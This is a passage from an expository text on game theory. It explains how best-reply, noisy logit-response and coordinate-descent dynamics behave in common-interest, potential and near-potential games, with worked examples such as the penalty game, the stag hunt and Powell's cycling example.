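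If we replace both 10s with a larger number $M$, nothing in the middle row or column changes, so (2,2) is still an equilibrium and best replies still lead to it from a third of the starts. But the players there miss out on $M-2$, which can be as large as we like. Best replies depend only on how payoffs rank within a row or column, so raising $M$ doesn't make the players any more likely to reach it.

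Computer scientists measure such losses with two ratios. The price of anarchy compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best. In a common-interest game with positive equilibrium payoffs, the price of stability is always 1. The price of anarchy is 1.5 in the three-by-three example and $M/2$ in the penalty game, so it has no upper limit. Neither ratio reflects how often play reaches each equilibrium. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) instead compares the optimum with the long-run outcomes of players who make mistakes.

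The penalty $k$ doesn't affect best replies, because a best reply never leads to it, but it matters to players who don't know what the other will do. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 each yield $(10+k)/3$ on average and action 2 yields 2/3, so action 2 is best if $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier tested this with simple learning programs, which estimated the value of their actions from experience and tried apparently inferior ones less and less often. The larger the penalty, the less often the programs ended at an outcome worth 10. At a penalty of −100, early random play made actions 1 and 3 look so bad that the programs were almost certain to end at the outcome worth 2.

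*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a version with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, where the payoff is −20 if one player chooses the first equilibrium's strategy and the other chooses the second's. Against a partner who chooses at random, the three strategies average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Learners who start from these averages settle on the equilibrium worth 4, the worst of the three. Best replies to the partner's current choice would reach each equilibrium from a third of the starting points.

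### Where a random start leads

The penalty game shows how bad an equilibrium can be, but not how good equilibria usually are. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which two players have $K$ strategies each and the potential ranks the $K^2$ profiles in random order. A large game of this kind has about $K/2$ equilibria, as do the random common-interest games described earlier. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting profiles from which play ends at that equilibrium. If the row player moves first, its starting strategy doesn't matter, so each basin consists of whole columns.

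Rank the equilibria from best to worst. Collevecchio and colleagues proved that in large games, the equilibrium ranked $\varepsilon K$ attracts an average of

$$e^{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}$$

columns. This falls from about 2.72 for the best equilibria to 1 for the worst. Good equilibria therefore have larger basins, but the advantage is modest, and no single equilibrium attracts much of a large game. With 100 strategies per player, play reaches the best equilibrium from only about 2.7% of starting profiles.

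Adding up the basins gives the probability that play from a random start reaches one of the best $\varepsilon K$ equilibria:

$$\left(1-\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}\right)e^{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}.$$

The players have a 59% chance of ending in the better half of the equilibria, a 13% chance of ending in the best tenth, and a 6% chance of ending in the worst tenth. The average rank of the equilibrium they reach is about $0.22K$, compared with $0.25K$ if they drew an equilibrium at random.

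Even a middling equilibrium, however, ranks very high among all profiles. With 100 strategies each, the 25th best of about 50 equilibria is roughly the 35th best of the 10,000 profiles. Collevecchio and colleagues also proved that the worst equilibrium is very unlikely to rank much below $K\log K$, which is about 460th in this case. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the players lose very little by missing the optimum. But these results concern only ranks. If the best profile paid a thousand times as much as any other, every basin would stay the same and most starts would lead to a far lower payoff than the best.

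### Selection by noise

Players who sometimes make mistakes can leave a poor equilibrium. In 1993, the economist Lawrence Blume proposed a rule now known as log-linear learning or logit response. On each turn, one player drawn at random revises, and chooses strategy $t_i$ with probability

$$p_i(t_i\mid s_{-i})=\frac{e^{u_i(t_i,s_{-i})/T}}{\sum_{r_i}e^{u_i(r_i,s_{-i})/T}}.$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, measures the noise. If $T$ is close to zero, the player almost always chooses a best reply, and if $T$ is very large, it chooses almost at random. Mistakes that lower the player's payoff more are less likely. At (B,X) with $T=1$, for example, a revising column player stays at X with probability 0.71, moves to Y, which lowers its payoff by 1, with probability 0.26, and moves to Z, which lowers its payoff by 3, with probability 0.04.

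Play never settles under this rule, but in a game with an exact potential $P$ we can calculate the share of time $\pi(s)$ that the players spend at each profile in the long run. Take two profiles $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. The denominator $D$ in the formula above is the same at both, because it depends only on what the others are doing. With $n$ players, moves from $s$ to $s'$ are as frequent as moves back if

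$$\pi(s)\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{e^{u_i(s')/T}}{D}=\pi(s')\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{e^{u_i(s)/T}}{D}.$$

Cancelling $n$ and $D$ and using the definition of an exact potential gives

$$\frac{\pi(s')}{\pi(s)}=e^{(u_i(s')-u_i(s))/T}=e^{(P(s')-P(s))/T}.$$

All these conditions hold if $\pi(s)$ is proportional to $e^{P(s)/T}$. Moves between any two neighbouring profiles are then equally frequent in both directions, so the shares stay constant. No other shares stay constant, because the players can eventually reach any profile from any other. The starting profile therefore has no influence in the long run.

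In a common-interest game, $P$ is the shared payoff, so the players spend more time at the optimum than at any less valuable profile. In the three-by-three example with $T=1$, the profile that pays 9 is $e^{9-6}$, or about 20, times as likely as the one that pays 6. The table shows how this changes with the noise, and how many turns players take on average to first reach (C,Z) from (B,X).

| Temperature | Time at the 9, relative to the 6 | Share of all time at the 9 | Average turns from the 6 to the 9 |
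|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 times | 37% | 12 |
| 1 | 20 times | 82% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 403 times | 98% | 36 |
| 0.25 | 163,000 times | 99.97% | 224 |
| 0.1 | 10 trillion times | almost 100% | 88,000 |

Lower noise makes mistakes at the optimum rarer, but it also lengthens the wait for the mistake that frees players from a poor equilibrium. The easiest way out of (B,X) is for the column player to move to Y by mistake, which lowers the payoff from 6 to 5. The row player can then gain by moving to C, and the column player by moving to Z. When $T$ is small, the column player makes this mistake on about one in $e^{1/T}$ of its turns. The column player has a one-in-two chance of getting each turn, and the row player has the same chance of getting the next one, before the column player corrects the mistake. The wait is therefore about $4e^{1/T}$ turns.

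Players take much longer to cross a deeper dip in payoff. In the penalty game, they must first drop to 0 to leave the equilibrium with payoff 2, so the wait grows like $e^{2/T}$. The penalty barely affects this wait, because the players reply to each other's current choices.

Players can try to get both benefits by starting with a lot of noise and gradually reducing it. Claus and Boutilier's learners did this and could still get stuck. By the time they had settled on the equilibrium with payoff 2, they were exploring so little that their chance of leaving was small and shrinking.

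The formula also gives the relative likelihood of individual profiles, and a large game may have far more mediocre profiles than good ones. Suppose 100 players each choose 0 or 1 and everyone receives the number of players who choose 1. With $T=1$, each player chooses 1 about 73% of the time, so the average payoff is about 73. The best profile, in which all 100 players choose 1, is the single most likely one, but it occurs only about once in 40 trillion turns.

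### When the result breaks down

If a game has an exact potential, how often each player gets to revise doesn't affect the long-run distribution, because player $i$'s chance of moving appears on both sides of the balance equation and cancels. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds that unequal revision rates do change the distribution when there is no exact potential.

In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) showed that players may no longer favour the profile with the highest potential if the potential is not exact. Measuring one player's payoffs in different units is enough to cause this. Suppose the row player receives the amounts below and the column player receives a tenth of them.

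| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 4 |

The table is a weighted potential, and both players prefer (U,L) to the other equilibrium, (D,R). But at (U,L) the column player loses only 0.3 by moving to R, after which the row player gains by moving to D. At (D,R), the smallest loss from a mistake that leads away is 0.4. Players therefore leave (U,L) more easily, and when the noise is low enough they spend almost all their time at (D,R), where both receive less. If the column player received the full amounts in the table, the smallest losses would be 3 at (U,L) and 1 at (D,R), and play would concentrate on (U,L).

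Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's general method uses the same kind of calculation. The waste of a move is the total payoff that the revising players give up by not choosing best replies. For each profile, we consider the sets of moves that lead to it from every other profile and find the smallest total waste. As the noise vanishes, only the profiles for which this total is lowest are still played a positive share of the time.

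When several players can revise at once, play may also fail to concentrate on the highest potential, even if the players share a payoff. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) discusses a game in which both players receive 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. When both are choosing A, each is indifferent between A and B, so if both revise, they may both pick B. That is the worst profile, and it is not an equilibrium. If each player revises with probability 1/2 in every round, they spend 1/33 of their time there, however low the noise. If each revises with probability 0.01, joint revisions are rare, and the share falls to about 0.04%. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines how far assumptions such as one-at-a-time revision can be relaxed before play stops concentrating on the highest potential.

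A weaker guarantee holds if, from every profile, some best-reply path leads to a strict equilibrium, where any player who switched alone would do worse. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved that play then concentrates on strict equilibria as the noise vanishes, as long as each player sometimes revises alone. The game with the single 0 has no strict equilibrium, so this result doesn't cover it. The three-by-three example meets the condition, but the result doesn't determine whether play will favour the 9 or the 6.

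According to Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, play concentrates on the strategy profiles with the highest potential under any revision rule if the game is symmetric, each player has two strategies, and choosing the higher strategy makes it more attractive to the others. Games in which higher strategies reinforce each other in this way are called supermodular. *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* extends the selection result to some supermodular games without an exact potential, and gives an example of a game that is not supermodular where it fails.

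### High potential, low payoffs

When players have different payoffs, the profile with the highest potential may be worse for everyone than another equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

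If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 1, while if both hunt hare, one who switches to the stag loses 2. The exact potential falls by these same amounts, so it is higher by 1 when both hunt hare than when both hunt the stag, although each hunter then receives 3 instead of 4. Under log-linear learning with noise level $T=0.5$, both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt the stag 12% of the time. At $T=0.1$, both hunt hare 99.995% of the time. Reducing the noise makes the outcome worse, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the potential is highest when both players defect.

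This cannot happen with a shared payoff. In a two-by-two common-interest game with two equilibria, switching alone from either equilibrium leads to the same two profiles. A switch to either profile therefore loses more when it starts from the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

### Moving together

Players could agree to switch at the same time instead of waiting for a mistake. Suppose that any group may change strategies together if every member gains. In a common-interest game, each such move raises the shared payoff, so play must still stop. With two players, it can stop only at the optimum, because the pair can move straight there from anywhere else. For example, they can switch together from (B,X) to (C,Z).

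With more than two players, letting pairs move together does not guarantee that a path reaches the optimum. Suppose that $n$ players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 if all choose 0, 2 if all choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If all choose 0, any group smaller than $n$ that switches gets nothing, so the players can improve only if all $n$ switch together. Guaranteeing the optimum in every common-interest game therefore requires allowing the whole group to move together.

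Finding such moves also requires a much larger search. With 100 players and two strategies each, there are 100 possible switches by one player, 4,950 by pairs and 161,700 by groups of three. Allowing groups of every size gives $2^{100}-1$ possible moves, which means comparing the current profile with every other one. Best replies are attractive partly because each player only has to compare its own strategies.

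The members of a group must also trust each other to switch. Suppose the players at (B,X) agree to switch, and each thinks the other will switch with probability $q$. The row player expects $9q$ from switching and $3q+6(1-q)$ from staying, so it switches only if $q>1/2$. The column player would still get 3 if it switched alone, so it needs only $q>1/4$. Neither has any reason to deceive the other, but the row player may still stay because it doubts that the column player will switch.

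If there are several optima, the players must also agree on one. In the penalty game with $k=-10$, two players who each pick 1 or 3 at random receive 0 on average, which is less than the 2 they already had. Claus and Boutilier tried learners that rated each action by its highest possible payoff, but these did poorly because they couldn't coordinate on one of the two 10s. Learners that also considered how likely the other player was to choose the matching action reached a 10 every time.

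One farsighted player can sometimes achieve what would otherwise take an agreement. At (B,X), the column player could move to Y and accept a payoff of 5 for a turn, knowing that the row player will reply with C. The column player then moves to Z and both receive 9. Claus and Boutilier suggest a similar tactic for the penalty game, in which one player repeatedly chooses the better action until the other follows. Such tactics require a player to predict the other's reply and accept a temporary loss, which a player who uses only best replies never does.

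Outside common-interest games, joint moves can create cycles even when a potential rules out cycles of single-player moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on potentials, two defectors can agree to cooperate, which raises their payoffs from 1 each to 6 each. One of them can then defect, raising its own payoff to 9 and reducing the other's to 0. The other then gains by defecting too, which returns them to mutual defection.

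## What changes when players have infinitely many strategies?

The proof that improvement paths end in common-interest games requires a finite number of strategy profiles. When players choose prices, quantities or probabilities, there are infinitely many. Their shared payoff still rises with every move, and it converges if it has an upper limit. But the gains can shrink towards zero, so the path may never end. The players may then approach a profile that is not an equilibrium, or keep moving without approaching any profile.

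With infinitely many strategies, even a single player can keep improving forever without approaching an equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as a payoff. Starting at 1/4, the player moves to 3/8, then 7/16, then 15/32, each time covering half the remaining distance to 1/2. Every move is an improvement, but the player never reaches 1/2, even though moving to 1 at any point would raise the payoff by more than 1/2.

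A best reply would take this player to 1 immediately, but some games have no best replies. In *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, Voorneveld (1996) discusses a game in which two players each name a whole number and receive their own number minus the other's. The sum of the numbers is an exact potential. Either player can always gain by naming a larger number, so the game has no equilibrium.

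### Ignoring small gains

Suppose players switch strategies only if they gain more than some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Monderer and Shapley proved that in a game with an exact potential and bounded payoffs, every path of such switches is finite and ends at an ε-equilibrium. The potential is also bounded, because $n$ players can get from any profile to any other in at most $n$ switches, and each switch changes the potential by no more than the range of one player's payoffs. The bound $R/\varepsilon$ from the section on speed therefore applies.

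For example, if Cournot's proprietors start at 6 and 3 and ignore gains of up to 0.01, they stop after four moves, at 4.125 and 3.9375, instead of approaching their equilibrium forever. The first proprietor could still gain about 0.009 by moving to 4.03125.

A generalized ordinal potential is not enough for this result. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and a player receives 1 if their number is larger than the other's and 0 otherwise. The larger of the two numbers rises with every improvement, so it is a generalized ordinal potential. But at every profile some player isn't ahead and can gain 1 by naming a number larger than the other's, so improvement paths never end and no profile is an ε-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

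This example needs two players with infinitely many strategies. Voorneveld proved that if only one player has infinitely many and payoffs are bounded, a generalized ordinal potential does guarantee an ε-equilibrium. In the proof, that player moves to a nearly best reply, then the others jump together to the combination of strategies with the highest potential, and these two steps repeat. The others have finitely many combinations, so one must recur. The potential is higher the second time, so the first player does at least as well as it did after last replying to that combination. It is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its best again, and the others cannot improve.

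### When best replies approach an equilibrium

We can use results from optimisation to find out when players who respond to every gain also approach an equilibrium. Coordinate descent minimises a function by adjusting one variable, or one block of variables, at a time. If every player's payoff is the negative of that function, each adjustment is a best reply.

Suppose the shared payoff is continuous and each strategy set is compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded. An infinite path then has at least one limit point, a profile that play comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If two players take turns choosing best replies, every limit point is an equilibrium. Player 2 is using a best reply at each profile reached just after its move, so by continuity it is also using one at any limit of these profiles. Player 1 moves next, and its gains shrink to zero because the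 payoff converges, so by continuity player 1 cannot gain by changing strategy at the limit either. The same argument covers the profiles after player 1's moves.

With three players moving in rotation, the argument fails for the player after next. The gain available to player 1 after player 3 moves still shrinks to zero, but player 2 moves only after player 1 has moved. Player 1 may change its strategy a lot for a tiny gain, and this change may remove a large gain that was available to player 2.

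Unique best replies rule this out. If player 1 cannot gain at the limit and has only one best reply there, its moves must shrink to zero along with its gains. Player 2 then faces almost the same profile as before, so its available gain must also shrink to zero. The same reasoning applies to each later player. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) credits a result of this kind to Dimitri Bertsekas. Best replies are unique if, for example, the payoff is strictly concave in each player's own strategy.

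Even if every limit point is an equilibrium, the players may not settle on one. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) gives an example of a smooth convex cost for two players whose choices never converge when they take turns minimising it. The cost approaches its minimum, but more than one profile attains it, and the players keep moving between them.

These arguments also apply to exact potentials, which are continuous if the payoffs are. An ordinal potential may not be. In another of Voorneveld's examples, two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and receive

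$$u_1=\frac{xy^6}{(x^2+y^2)^3},\qquad u_2=\frac{x^6y}{(x^2+y^2)^3},$$

or 0 if both choose 0. The payoffs are continuous, and $xy/(x^2+y^2)^3$ is an ordinal potential away from (0,0). If the players start at (1,1) and take turns halving their numbers, every move is an improvement. The potential rises without limit, but each player's payoff, measured whenever the numbers are equal, falls from 1/8 towards 0. No ordinal potential for this game has a maximum.

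### Three players circling a cube

Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, found smooth functions of three variables for which coordinate descent approaches a closed loop that contains no solution. In the best-known example, three players choose numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and share the payoff

$$u=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3-\sum_{i=1}^3\bigl(\max(|x_i|-1,\,0)\bigr)^2.$$

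*Non-convergence and Cycling* points out that the payoff has no upper limit if the players can choose any numbers. If we restrict the numbers to the range from −2 to 2, the highest payoff is 9, at (2,2,2) and (−2,−2,−2).

If the other two players' numbers add up to $s$, the best reply has the same sign as $s$ and size $1+|s|/2$, capped at 2. If $s=0$, every number from −1 to 1 is a best reply. In the table, players 1, 2 and 3 take turns making best replies, in that order.

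| Mover | Profile after the move | Shared payoff | Gain available to the player after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (−1.8, 1.4, −1.2) | −2.88 | 9.36 |
| 1 | (1.1, 1.4, −1.2) | −1.67 | 7.04 |
| 2 | (1.1, −1.05, −1.2) | −1.27 | 5.99 |
| 3 | (1.1, −1.05, 1.025) | −1.12 | 5.48 |
| 1 | (−1.013, −1.05, 1.025) | −1.05 | 5.24 |
| 2 | (−1.013, 1.006, 1.025) | −1.03 | 5.12 |
| 3 | (−1.013, 1.006, −1.003) | −1.01 | 5.06 |

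After six moves the signs are the same as at the start, and each number is 64 times closer to 1 or −1. Play therefore approaches a loop through six corners of a cube, where the payoff is −1. None of these corners is an equilibrium. At (1,1,−1), for example, player 3 could gain 5 by moving to 2. But player 2 moves first, to about −1, which nearly cancels player 1's number and leaves player 3 with almost nothing to gain.

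In the limit, each mover is indifferent, and the corners form the same kind of loop as in the three-player example with ties in the section on common-interest games. Requiring a strict gain breaks that loop, but it doesn't stop the path here, because every move still brings a gain, even as the gains shrink toward zero.

The loop is fragile. Let $e_k$ be the amount by which the $k$th number in the sequence exceeds 1 in size, counting the three starting numbers. The best-reply formula gives

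$$e_k=\tfrac12(e_{k-2}-e_{k-1}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k=\frac{A}{2^k}+B(-1)^k.$$

Powell's starting point makes $B$ zero. A small error makes it nonzero, and because this second term does not shrink, it eventually outweighs the first and play leaves the loop. In a computer run in *Convergence Analysis for Block Coordinate Decent Algorithm and Powell's Examples*, the loop broke after 52 steps, when the first term had become as small as the computer's rounding errors. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) notes that all but one of Powell's examples are unstable in this way. The exception is a cycle that survives small errors.

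Ignoring small gains also breaks the loop. If the players in the table ignore gains of up to 0.01, player 1 does not move on the seventh turn. Player 2 then moves to −2 and gains 5.06. The other two then do the same, and play stops at (−2,−2,−2).

Choosing the mover at random also works. Near the loop, a player who has just moved stays put if chosen again, the next player in rotation continues the cycle, and the third player leaves it. Each is equally likely to be chosen, so play leaves the loop after three turns on average.

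Best replies in random order lead to equilibrium in every game with compact strategy sets and a continuous exact potential, even without unique best replies. Let $g$ be the most that any of the $n$ players can gain by switching strategy. The potential rises by at least $g/n$ on average each turn, and its total rise cannot exceed $R$, so the expected sum of $g$ over all turns is at most $nR$. So $g$ tends to zero with probability one, and every limit point is an equilibrium.

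A third remedy is to add a penalty to each update for the squared distance moved, so that players won't cross the cube for a tiny gain. According to *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016), coordinate descent with this penalty converges in Powell's example.

### A kink in the shared payoff

Unique best replies can lead to an equilibrium that is far from optimal. In a common-interest game from Krishnan, Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and both receive

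$$5-|x_1+x_2|-0.1(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

The payoff is highest at (0,0), where it equals 5. But if player 1 is at 4, player 2's best reply is −4, and play stops there with a payoff of 1.8. If player 1 moved from 4 to 3, the change in the last term would raise the payoff by 0.7, but the two numbers would no longer sum to zero, which would lower it by 1. If both players moved one unit towards zero, the payoff would rise to 3.2.

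Every profile $(t,-t)$ with $t$ between −5 and 5 is an equilibrium for the same reason. If the players start at (10,5) and player 1 moves first, play stops after one move, at (−5,5), where the payoff is 0.

The payoff has a sharp ridge along the line $x_1+x_2=0$. Raising the payoff requires moving diagonally along the ridge, but a player moving alone can only step off it. Not every kink traps players this way. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* describes a kinked function that traps coordinate descent when rotated by 45 degrees but not by 18.

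Krishnan and colleagues propose choosing all players' strategies together at each step to maximise the potential minus $\beta$ times the squared distance from the current profile. With $\beta=0.1$, this takes the players from (4,−4) to (2,−2), then (1,−1), and so on towards (0,0). The method requires a coordinator because neither player would make these moves alone.

### Why smooth concave payoffs have no poor equilibria

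A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. The payoff in the last example is concave, so the kink creates the poor equilibria. If players choose from intervals and their shared payoff is concave and differentiable, every equilibrium is optimal.

To see why, compare an equilibrium $x$ with any other profile $y$. No player can gain by moving alone towards its strategy in $y$, so the payoff's slope in each of these directions is zero or negative. For a differentiable payoff, the slope along the line from $x$ to $y$ is the sum of these slopes, so it is also zero or negative. A concave function that doesn't rise at the start of a line can't rise later along it, so the payoff at $y$ is no higher than at $x$.

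The second step fails because the payoff has a kink at (4,−4). The slope there is −0.2 when either player moves alone towards zero. If the payoff were differentiable, the slope when both move together would be −0.4, the sum of the two separate slopes, but it is +1.6.

The same argument applies to any exact potential. In 1997 Abraham Neyman proved the stronger result that, in a game with a smooth concave potential, even players who coordinate through shared random signals are in equilibrium only if they choose profiles that maximise the potential. Krishnan and colleagues show that the potential can also include terms with kinks if each of these terms depends on only one player's strategy, because their slopes still add up.

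There are also results on speed. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* gives a bound for smooth functions when the mover is chosen at random and no strategy limits get in the way. Suppose that the payoff curves downwards at a rate of at least $\sigma$ in every direction and at most $L$ when one player moves alone. After $k$ best replies, the expected distance from the highest payoff is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{nL}\right)^k$$

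times the original distance. For Cournot's two proprietors, applied to their potential, $\sigma=1$ and $L=2$, so the bound shrinks by a quarter each turn. The actual expected reduction is three eighths, because half the turns go to the proprietor who has just moved, and the other half close three quarters of the gap.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, strategies that optimise the potential need not be best for the players as a group. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) study team members who minimise their own costs rather than the team's. They give an exact test for whether every equilibrium is optimal for the team when each member chooses one number from an interval and the costs are smooth and convex. At each equilibrium, a small change in any member's number must either have no first-order effect on the team's cost or move the member's cost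 and the team's cost in the same direction. The second case occurs only when the member's number is at an end of the interval.

Cournot's proprietors would maximise their joint profit by selling 6 in total, but at the equilibrium each sells 4. If either sold slightly less, joint profit would rise but that proprietor would not gain, so the test fails. If each spring can supply at most 2, each proprietor sells 2. Selling more would raise both individual and joint profit, but neither can, so the equilibrium is optimal for the pair.

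Xu and colleagues also bound how far an equilibrium can be from the team's optimum when the test fails. If the team's cost curves upwards at a rate of at least $\kappa$ in every direction, and the members' marginal costs differ from the team's by at most $\xi$ overall, every equilibrium lies within $\xi/\kappa$ of that optimum.

### Mixed strategies in continuous time

A finite game also has infinitely many profiles if players can choose probabilities. Expected payoffs are then continuous, but a shared payoff usually isn't concave. Coordination, the version of Matching Pennies in which both players want the coins to match, is an example. Let $a$ be player 1's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and define $b$ the same way for player 2. The shared payoff is $ab$. If both players randomise equally, $a=b=0$ and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so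 this is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0, although both players would get 1 if they matched for certain.

A player who isn't indifferent always has a pure best reply, so randomising has little effect on players who move one at a time. It matters more in continuous-time best-reply dynamics, where every player gradually shifts probability towards a best reply:

$$\dot x_i=b_i(x_{-i})-x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is player $i$'s mixed strategy and $b_i(x_{-i})$ is its best reply to the other players' strategies. All the players move at once, but a shared payoff cannot fall as it can when they jump straight to their best replies. In a short time $h$, each player moves about a fraction $h$ of the way to its best reply. The players' separate gains are proportional to $h$, while the effect of their moves on one another is proportional to $h^2$, which is negligible when $h$ is small. The payoff therefore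 rises at a rate equal to the sum of the gains each player would get if it alone switched to its best reply.

In *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) proved that in almost every potential game, best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. The result holds for exact and weighted potentials, and they proved it separately for common-interest games, which make up a negligible share of potential games. The distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially from almost every starting point, as Christopher Harris had conjectured.

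In Coordination, suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.4. Player 1 shifts towards tails and player 2 towards heads. Player 2 reaches one half first, after 0.18 units of time, when player 1 is still at two thirds. From then on, both shift towards heads, and each player's probability of tails falls by a factor of $e$ per unit of time. If they had started at 0.8 and 0.2, they would have reached one half together. They could then stay there for any length of time before moving to either pure equilibrium, so the equation doesn't determine what happens next. But only starting points with $a=-b$ lead there, and these form a line, which has zero area.

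The general proof uses the same two features. Near a mixed equilibrium, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, but its value differs from the equilibrium value only by an amount proportional to the distance squared. A path that converges to the equilibrium must therefore arrive in finite time. But the process cannot shrink a region with positive volume to zero volume in finite time, so the starting points of such paths must form a set with zero volume.

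### Trying strategies at random

Players may not be able to compute a best reply when they have infinitely many strategies. Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, study players who take turns at random. On each turn, a player tries a random number from an interval and keeps it only if it raises their payoff. Each player's payoff depends on their own number and the sum of everyone's numbers. The payoff has a single peak in the player's own number, and the player's best reply falls by less than one unit when the others' total rises by one.

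They prove that in almost all such games, play converges to an equilibrium if, at every equilibrium that is stable under a smooth version of best-reply adjustment, the players' best replies either all rise or all fall as the others' total increases.

Quadratic payoffs show why the signs matter. Measure each player's number $a_i$ from its equilibrium value, and let $B_i$ be the slope of its best reply. If all the slopes have the same sign, the game has the weighted potential

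$$P=-\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{2|B_i|}\pm\sum_{i<j}a_ia_j,$$

with a plus if the slopes are positive and a minus if they are negative. When $P$ has its peak at the equilibrium, improvements can only bring play closer to that peak in terms of $P$. This is always so for slopes between −1 and 0. For positive slopes, it requires $\sum_i B_i/(1+B_i)<1$, which is also the condition that Dindoš and Mezzetti use for stability near an equilibrium.

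If the slopes have opposite signs, overshooting can carry players away from equilibrium. Suppose player 1's best reply is half of player 2's number, and player 2's is minus half of player 1's. Best replies from (1,0) spiral towards the equilibrium at (0,0). But player 2 could also improve by moving to −0.9, after which player 1 could improve by moving to −1.8, almost twice as far from equilibrium as where player 1 started. Dindoš and Mezzetti give a two-player game with opposite slopes and a single equilibrium in which the random process does not converge.

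If the players in that game can choose only from a finite grid of strategies, the game is weakly acyclic, so random better replies eventually reach an equilibrium of the grid game close to the original equilibrium. But the average time this takes grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

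## What if the players' interests are only nearly the same?

Suppose two players with two strategies each receive 0 at every profile, so every profile is an equilibrium. Now add a game of Matching Pennies with stake ε. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 2ε, but the loser can always gain 2ε by turning their coin over, so best replies cycle forever, however small ε is. The guarantee for common-interest games therefore no longer holds once interests differ at all. This cycle does little harm, though, because no player can gain more than 2ε by switching.

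The first game is so easily disrupted because it consists entirely of ties. In *Dynamics in near-potential games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) point out that if a game has no ties, a small enough change in payoffs leaves all the improving moves the same. In the three-by-three common-interest example, any two payoffs in the same row or column differ by at least 1, so we could change each player's payoffs by any amounts below 0.5 without affecting any improvement path. Larger changes can reverse some improving moves and create cycles.

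### Ignoring gains up to the mismatch

Take any function $P$ of the profile, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all players and all single switches, between the mover's gain and the change in $P$:

$$|\Delta u_i-\Delta P|\le\delta.$$

A switch that gains more than $\delta$ must raise $P$. A path made only of such switches can't return to an earlier profile, so in a finite game it must end at a profile where no player can gain more than $\delta$ by switching, which is a $\delta$-equilibrium. If $\delta=0$, this is the usual proof for exact potentials.

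With two players, we can use the average of their payoffs as $P$. If their payoffs never differ by more than $d$, each payoff is within $d/2$ of the average, so $\delta$ is at most $d$. In the following game, the players share the payoff $P$ and also play Matching Pennies for a stake of 5.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 22, 32 ($P=27$) | 5, −5 ($P=0$) |
| **B** | 23, 13 ($P=18$) | 4, 14 ($P=9$) |

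Here $\delta=10$. From (T,L), the row player gains 1 by moving to B, the column player gains 1 by moving to R, and the row player gains 1 by moving back to T. Each of these moves lowers $P$ by 9. The column player then gains 37 by moving back to L, which raises $P$ by 27 and completes the cycle.

If the players ignore gains of up to 10, they make only the last of these moves. Play that starts at (T,R) moves to (T,L) and stops there, and play that starts anywhere else stays where it is. Players who start at (B,R) keep receiving 4 and 14, although they would receive 22 and 32 at (T,L).

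When players have infinitely many strategies, they need a small extra margin $\varepsilon$. If they move only for gains above $\delta+\varepsilon$, each move raises $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the bound $R/\varepsilon$ from the section on speed applies. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves this for players who choose numbers from intervals, and calls $P$ an α-potential function, with α in place of δ. In the paper's main application, each player's payoff depends on a weighted total of its neighbours' choices. If every pair of neighbours influence each other equally, the game has an exact potential. Otherwise α is proportional to the asymmetry of the network.

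Every game with bounded payoffs has an α-potential function for some α, as Guo, Li and Zhang (2024) note in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*. We can set $P=0$ everywhere and let α be the most any player can gain by switching, but then the guarantee is empty. It becomes useful when α is small compared with what the players have at stake. Guo and colleagues show that this happens in some large games that unfold over time. If each of $N$ players is affected by the others only through the overall distribution of their states and actions, α shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, even when the players have different costs.

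### Players who take every gain

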